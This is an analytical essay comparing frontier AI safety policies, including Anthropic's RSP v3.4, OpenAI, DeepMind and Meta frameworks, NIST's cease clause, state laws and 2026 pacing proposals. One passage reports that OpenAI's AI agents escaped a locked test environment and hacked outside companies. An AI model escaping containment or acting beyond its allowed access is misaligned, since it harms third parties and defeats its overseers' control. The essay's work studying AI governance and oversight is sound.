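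Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update, explains the change. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

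Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Critics also complained that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the old policy was binding.

Calling this a breach of the policy's terms goes too far, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy and it published the new text. But the critics are right on the more important point that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when competitors were moving fast and pausing was expensive, which is when such a promise is most useful.

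### When Anthropic still promises a delay

Version 3.4 contains two promises to delay development and deployment. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, and both depend on what rivals are doing.

| | Rivals can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Rivals cannot show this, or the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
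| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong safety argument, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | Same |
| A rival has such a model or will have one soon | Delay until Anthropic matches or exceeds the rivals' overall protection | No promise to delay |

Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because of the situation that its promises don't cover. That situation is also the most likely one, because the promises require "clear" or "strong" evidence about other companies, and Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information. Suppose three rivals are close behind and two of them have excellent safeguards. If the third discloses nothing, Anthropic has no duty to delay.

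The two promises to delay also don't cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but couldn't speed up AI research much, because it wouldn't meet the definition of "highly capable." Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections or something stronger for such a model.

After readers questioned the wording of Version 3.0, Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. In the current text, Anthropic adds that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. This is a statement of intent, with no condition that outsiders can check.

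The new policy does add some safeguards on the decision. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve the report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it.

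### What other developers promise

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have written their own frameworks. The table uses the 2025 editions for these three companies.

| Developer | Training | Release | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delay in the two situations above | Delay in the same situations | No separate promise to stop |
| OpenAI | Halt at "Critical" capability until it has specified adequate safeguards | No release at "High" capability without adequate safeguards | Covers significant agents used only inside the company |
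| Google DeepMind | A hold is one possible response | Requires a review that finds the risk acceptable | Similar review for large internal deployments of some models |
| Meta | Stop at "critical" risk that it cannot mitigate | No release at "high" risk | Access limited to a small group |

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework contains the clearest promise to stop training, but the threshold is high. For AI that improves AI, one sign of Critical capability is that developing a new generation of models takes one-fifth as long as equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress.

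Google DeepMind's promises are less definite. In the first edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, the company wrote that it would put deployment or development on hold, or adopt additional protocols, if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 edition, its response "may" involve a hold. The September 2025 edition extended safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. This is useful because a company could otherwise use a dangerous model internally for months without such a review.

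Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the framework's critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. However dangerous a Meta model was, it might not count as critical if another company's model already offered the same help.

### Clauses about rivals

Meta's threshold includes a comparison with other systems, while OpenAI has an explicit clause that lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, conclude that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than that developer.

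Anthropic wrote in a similar footnote to its 2024 policy that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. In its February 2025 edition, Google DeepMind made its adoption of some measures depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

The reasoning behind these clauses, that strong safeguards on one model achieve little if an attacker can use another, is only partly true. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop 50% of the people who seek help with a weapon, while OpenAI's stop 99%. If everyone tries both models and the outcomes are independent, 50.5% of them get help. If OpenAI then relaxed its safeguards to stop only 60%, 70% would get help.

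If instead only people who had already beaten the rival's safeguards could get past OpenAI's weaker ones, relaxing OpenAI's safeguards would change nothing. The truth is probably somewhere in between, so OpenAI would need evidence about how attackers behave before it could honestly use the clause. Meeting the condition that it stay more protective than the rival would not be enough, because stopping 60% meets that condition.

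### Delays and limited releases

Developers have held back models on safety grounds even when no policy clearly required it. In February 2019, before any of these policies existed, OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model because it feared misuse such as mass-produced fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November.

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish, so that it could run more safety tests. The extra tests made sense because nobody can recall weights once they are published. OpenAI released the model in August. The company's Preparedness Framework required it to assess the model before release, but did not require a delay of any particular length.

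Claude Opus 4 is the clearest example of a policy affecting a release. Anthropic had not established that the model needed ASL-3 protections but could not rule it out, so it applied them as a precaution. The policy led to stronger safeguards without any announced delay, as a pause commitment does when the developer prepares in time.

The best-known limited release came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access only to selected organizations that could use it to find and repair flaws in important software. In the model's system card, a technical report published alongside it, Anthropic stated that the RSP had not required this restriction.

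The policy's list of dangerous capabilities supports that statement. It covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic therefore used its own judgment to limit Mythos Preview over a danger that its formal commitments did not address. This is good evidence that a developer can give up sales for safety reasons, but weaker evidence about pause commitments, because Anthropic could have released the model widely without breaking one.

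### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met one of the thresholds in its policy. The threshold concerns the danger that AI systems will do so much of AI research that new capabilities arrive faster than anyone can make them safe.

Anthropic counts the threshold as met in either of two situations. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. In the second, the company comes to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, automation could plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

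Double the rate means two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year combines three times as much computing power with algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, a year brings 9 × 9, or an 81-fold gain. More generally:

Acceleration = log(gain in a year) / log(gain in a normal year)

An acceleration of 1.5 would correspond to a 27-fold gain, and one of 1.97 to a gain of about 76.

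The last of those values matters because of a disagreement over Anthropic's August risk report, which put the acceleration below 2. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted version and calculated from its figures that the acceleration was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

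With numbers this close, small differences in the definition can decide the result. Anthropic had revised the definition on July 8, a week before the date the report covered. Under the revision, the threshold is not met if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. The company reasoned that such a trend might not lead to further acceleration. This is a defensible way to identify runaway progress, but heavy dependence on AI for research does not meet the threshold by itself.

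In May, METR (2026) had also criticized Anthropic's previous report, from February, for not adequately supporting its conclusion about automated research. METR considered the report's survey of model use weak evidence, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

### METR's assessment and the November filing

On November 5, METR published a broader study based on internal data and staff interviews. It estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a wide uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. One of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already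 crossed its threshold.

Outsiders cannot fully check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. That is much better than unexplained redactions, but readers have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points.

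Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so its next statements appeared in filings for investors. On October 26 it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it added that this had happened before. On November 10 it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

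A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the company's overall direction. Acting on a forecast is sensible, since the research behind a faster model is already done by the time its test results are available. But Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

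### What the threshold required

Meeting the threshold did not automatically require a pause. Under Version 3.4, Anthropic's own plan at this point is to:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior by employees or models
- assess Claude's behavior systematically, including by examining the model's internal workings
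- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its public bug bounties combined
- publish its progress, with review by at least one independent expert body

Some of this work was under way before the announcement. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on October 6 it completed the goal of finding ways around its safeguards, though that goal covered only the filters against chemical and biological weapons.

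The recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. A developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also be able to show that malicious insiders, up to the chief executive, could not do so, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Anthropic does not commit to meeting these standards alone.

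Anthropic would have to delay if it clearly led its rivals, or if all the relevant rivals could show that they had contained the risk. The first of these promises covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so a determination based on future models could trigger it. But for that promise to apply, Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor was about to develop a similar model.

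Anthropic's earlier policy was stricter on this point. From March 2025 it included a threshold for dramatic acceleration in AI development, with required safeguards, and the company had committed generally not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic might have argued that its safeguards were adequate, but it would have had to make that argument to continue.

In the November filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more. It had already called for AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown, according to a June report, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) took the October filing as a sign that the company would accept evaluators working inside it but would not slow down alone.

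### What laws and governments add

Laws could supply the outside pressure that voluntary promises lack, but most of the new rules for frontier developers concern disclosure.

| Measure | Main demand | Can it require a halt? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Signatories assess severe risks and proceed only if these are acceptable | The code is voluntary, but the European Commission can restrict or recall a model under the AI Act |
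| California's SB 53 (2025) | Large developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | No general power, though a developer must keep promises in its framework |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Large developers publish safety measures and report incidents within 72 hours | No, after lawmakers agreed to remove a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Companies set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | No, the commitments are voluntary |

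The EU code comes closest to the cease clause. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to develop, release or use a model only if the model's severe risks are acceptable. The company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable, but must justify them to the European Commission's AI Office. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it, whether or not the developer has signed the code. That could stop sales in the EU, but would not necessarily end training elsewhere.

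California's law works less directly. It requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so a promise in that framework to pause becomes a legal duty, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. A company that expects a costly pause therefore has an incentive to weaken its promise beforehand.

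A developer can also put its more ambitious promises in a different document. Anthropic notes in Version 3.4 that it uses separate compliance frameworks where laws such as SB 53 define catastrophic risk differently. To know whether California could enforce a commitment, an outsider has to check which document contains it.

New York's legislature originally went further, passing a bill in June 2025 that would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments removed this prohibition, which could have prevented a release even when the developer had followed its own framework.

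The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. In August 2026, it finalized a framework for testing frontier models but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News. On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. On December 3, the White House announced dates for carrying out the accord, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

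A company that ignored its own threshold would find that harder to hide than it is now, because an auditor could discover it. The minimum standards for internal controls, due by January 31, 2027, will partly determine whether the auditor's findings would reach anyone able to stop the model.

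## The NIST clause and developers' pause commitments compared

A frontier developer can adopt NIST's framework alongside its own safety policy. The two can lead to different decisions about the same model because NIST's cease clause and the developers' pause commitments differ on almost every point.

| | NIST's cease clause | Developers' pause commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Who should follow it | Any organization that develops or deploys AI | The company that wrote the policy |
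| Risks that count | Any unacceptable negative risk, including harm already occurring | A few severe dangers, such as biological weapons |
| What triggers a stop | "Unacceptable" risk, with three examples but no test | A model crosses a capability threshold before its safeguards are ready |
| Who judges | Not specified; in practice, the organization | The company, sometimes with its board or outside reviewers |
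| Training | Covered, as part of development | Covered by some companies, usually only at the highest threshold |
| Rivals' conduct | Not mentioned | Can loosen or cancel some commitments |
| When work may resume | When the organization can "sufficiently" manage the risks | Usually when the safeguards are ready |
| Who can check | Nobody has a right to | Outside evaluators, as far as the company lets them |
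| How the text can change | NIST revises it, with a formal review due by 2028 | The company rewrites it when it chooses |
| What follows a breach | No penalty | Bad publicity, and in California sometimes a fine |

NIST's clause covers far more systems and harms than the developers' pause commitments do. It applies to a hospital's dosing program or a government system that issues debt notices as much as to a frontier model. The developers' commitments would not have stopped Australia's robodebt scheme, even if a frontier developer had supplied the system, because wrongful debts are not among the dangers they list.

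The developers' policies are more useful than the NIST clause for the dangers they list, because they specify thresholds and required safeguards. A developer could use its own thresholds as its risk tolerance under NIST's framework. It would then have both a standard for "unacceptable" and a recommendation to stop that makes no exception for competition.

A company also cannot change NIST's text shortly before a release, as it can with its own commitments. Anthropic, for example, narrowed a security standard eight days before releasing a model that had to meet it. The stability of NIST's text offers limited protection, however, because a company can change its own view of which risks are acceptable without changing the clause.

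Neither text has anything like the federal "must", which requires agencies to stop using noncompliant AI.

### One dangerous model under both texts

Suppose a developer's new model passes all its commercial tests for coding, accuracy with customers and running cost, but is not good enough to speed up AI research much. The safety team then asks 50 science graduates to plan a biological attack as an exercise. Of the 25 who use the model, 14 produce a workable plan, compared with 5 of the 25 who work without it. The filters and security the model needs will take another eight weeks, and a rival plans to release a similar model in two.

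The commercial results establish only that the model achieves its purposes, which is half of the determination in Manage 1.1. The pause commitments do not depend on these results.

The result of the exercise probably fits NIST's example of a catastrophic risk being present. But NIST does not specify how much help with a weapon is too much, so a manager could argue that a plan on paper is far from an attack. That argument is harder to make if the company's policy defined the test and the passing score in advance. If the policy only describes the danger in words, someone still has to decide whether 14 against 5 crosses the threshold.

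Under NIST's clause, a developer that judges the risk unacceptable should hold the release and stop making the model more capable, though engineers could finish the safeguards. The clause leaves open whether employees may keep using the model.

Under the company policies, the answer depends on who built it:

- OpenAI and Meta could not release the model if they rated its danger "high", but could continue training it unless it reached their top threshold.
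- Google DeepMind could release it only if a review found the risk acceptable.
- Anthropic's promises to delay would not apply, because the model cannot automate AI research. The company plans to keep strong protections on such models anyway.

The rival's plans do not change what NIST recommends. The developer might argue that its release will add little risk once attackers can use the rival's model, and NIST does not rule out that argument. OpenAI could not yet use its exception for rivals, because the rival has not released anything. If the rival released its model in week two without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could consider relaxing its requirements, subject to the conditions in its policy.

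After eight weeks the safeguards are finished. Under NIST's clause, the developer can decide for itself that work may resume. A company policy may set a test, such as requiring that hired attackers fail to get past the filters. If the attackers succeed, the delay continues. Neither the clause nor the policy limits how long the delay can last.

### The argument against pausing alone

By then the rival has been selling its model for six weeks. Developers who reject pausing alone argue that:

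1. rivals will continue
2. the total risk will therefore not fall
3. the careful developer will lose its influence over the industry and over governments

On this view, a developer that pauses alone hurts itself and achieves nothing, or even makes the world more dangerous. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes an Anthropic essay in which the company warned that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the missing public deliberation.

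Some evidence suggests that rivals would continue. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the appeal, but no developer paused. Because no company paused first, this does not show what the others would have done if one had.

Anthropic's strategy gives a reason to think that some other developers might follow if it paused. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices spread. Amodei writes that when new recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, those companies almost always become more interested in it. A pause costs far more than most safety practices, so fewer companies would copy it, but if Anthropic's example is powerful, it is hard to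 believe that none would.

A US slowdown might also slow Chinese developers. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies train on the outputs of US models and could steal US algorithms, so weaker US models would give them less to work with. This supports a slowdown by all US companies more than a pause by one, because Chinese companies could turn to another US company's models if only one paused.

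The claim that total risk will not fall does not follow even if every rival continues. Suppose the careful developer's models have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe and each of four rivals' models has a 2% chance. If these are independent:

Total risk = 1 − (1 − c) × (1 − r)⁴

With c = 1% and r = 2%, the total is 8.7%. If the careful developer stops, c becomes zero and the total falls to 7.8%. The pause therefore lowers the total unless it makes the rivals more dangerous, raising r to about 2.25% or more.

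If a careful developer stops, its rivals might gain its customers and spend the money on faster development, or they might miss the safety research it would have published. But they might also feel less hurried with one fewer competitor close behind. Whether stopping helps also depends on the danger. Someone planning an attack may need only one poorly protected model, so withholding a second may not help much. If the danger is that a model acts harmfully on its own, there is one fewer possible source for each model that nobody builds.

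The loss of influence depends mostly on the length of the pause. Anthropic recently delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment work, though no incident had forced it to. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it suggests investors did not think the company was giving up its position.

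Amodei also concedes that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) uses this concession against Anthropic, arguing that if the company can set an example from second place, it has less reason to hurry to stay first.

OpenAI has also paused voluntarily. In July 2026 it revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause model training. The trigger was actual harm, as in NIST's clause, rather than a capability threshold.

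These delays show that a developer can tolerate a brief stop, but they may not postpone dangerous capabilities by much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone them by a median of two or three days, because research continued in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that this is probably a slight underestimate. The delay may still be worthwhile, since its main purpose was to secure the model's weights and improve alignment.

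The argument against pausing unilaterally is therefore a good reason not to halt indefinitely while rivals are close behind, but a much weaker reason to reject the eight-week delay in the example, which the developer could survive and would use to finish specific safeguards.

### Coordinated pausing and antitrust law

If the main obstacle is that rivals continue, the obvious remedy is for developers to stop together. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed the most developed plan for this, which Felstead summarizes:

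1. Developers or evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the risk.
5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds set in advance.

In the example, the rival would have to hold its release too, so the careful developer would lose no customers to it, and someone planning an attack could not switch to the rival's model.

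The plan may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat some kinds as illegal per se, whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause is in form an agreement among competitors not to develop or sell products.

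The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk, while a formal pact carries the most risk. Alaga and Schuett also describe an arrangement in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

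If developers adopted binding commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating, a pause would be more likely to hold, but a plaintiff could also more easily prove that an illegal agreement existed.

A court might not accept safety as a defense in an antitrust case. The Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would endanger the public. A court could treat AI differently because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers have to consider that finding out would take years of litigation, and that the company would owe three times the plaintiffs' losses if it lost.

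An exemption from antitrust law would remove the problem, but companies could also use one to agree on prices or divide up customers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Felstead opposes a general exemption too, and suggests that regulators explain when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, but one would be a better solution because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors.

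Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". NIST's clause partly specifies the first two, but not who adjudicates.

### The 2026 proposals to pace development

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). According to its website, 1,171 people had signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

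In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company with roughly an employee's access, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments worldwide. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for others.

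His second essay, on November 30, outlined a possible US law. The law would require developers to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to accept outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government could block any release, training or internal use that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public".

The law would also impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more capable model to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the period. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily.

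Lifland supports most of this but thinks it is too weak. Using its model, the AI Futures Project estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if it stayed in force throughout. These estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait rest on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

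Amodei and Lifland disagree more deeply about what slowing down is for. Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. That promise resembles NIST's clause, since it makes no exception for what rivals do and gives no test for when to stop. Lifland wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to seek an agreement with China, and resume slowly only if China refuses. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than any US lead.

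OpenAI's leaders published a memo on the same day as Amodei's second essay. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), they proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and developers would prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many companies building small custom models cannot. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, that would be a minor expense for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but a startup with $10 million could not afford it.

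This is a good reason to define "frontier" narrowly. It is a weaker objection to Amodei's plan as he describes it, because his principles concern frontier companies and models, and most small custom models would not qualify. Exempting small models would also be risky, since some could be dangerous and people can download and modify them. The law would need to base the exemption on what a model can do as well as on the size of the company.

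Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he does not want compliance to shield a company from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

Suspicion of Amodei's motives is still reasonable. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) supports regulation but objects to letting the industry design it, noting that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks asked in September why companies needed the government's permission to slow down. A company can slow down on its own without permission, as Anthropic's own delay shows, but companies may need the government's help to coordinate a slowdown.

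### Which gaps the proposals would fill

A law like the one Amodei describes would most clearly fix the problem of competitive pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve some freedom to proceed when competitors are less careful, and they would have less reason to do so if every US frontier developer had to meet the same requirements. Competition from developers in other countries would still be a reason to hesitate before pausing. A company also could not rewrite the law shortly before a launch, as it can with its own policy.

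If the government could block training or release, the developer would no longer have the final judgment, as it does under NIST's clause and the company policies. But the government's decision would depend on the same undefined word, "unacceptable". Lifland expects such decisions to be contested because nobody can yet measure these risks well, though he would still rather have the government decide than the companies.

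A waiting period is easier to apply because it mostly requires counting days, but someone would have to decide which models are capable enough to trigger it. Unless the agency extended it, it would end on schedule even if the model was unsafe. It would not restrict selling the model, so in the example above it would not delay the release or protect anyone from a biological attack.

Embedded evaluators would make it easier to check what a company does with models it has not released. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds unfinished safeguards two days before a launch needs to be able to call someone who can stop the launch.

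These proposals would do little about the everyday systems that NIST's clause also covers. A county could keep using a faulty scoring model, and a hospital a faulty dosing program, because neither would come close to meeting the definition of a frontier developer.
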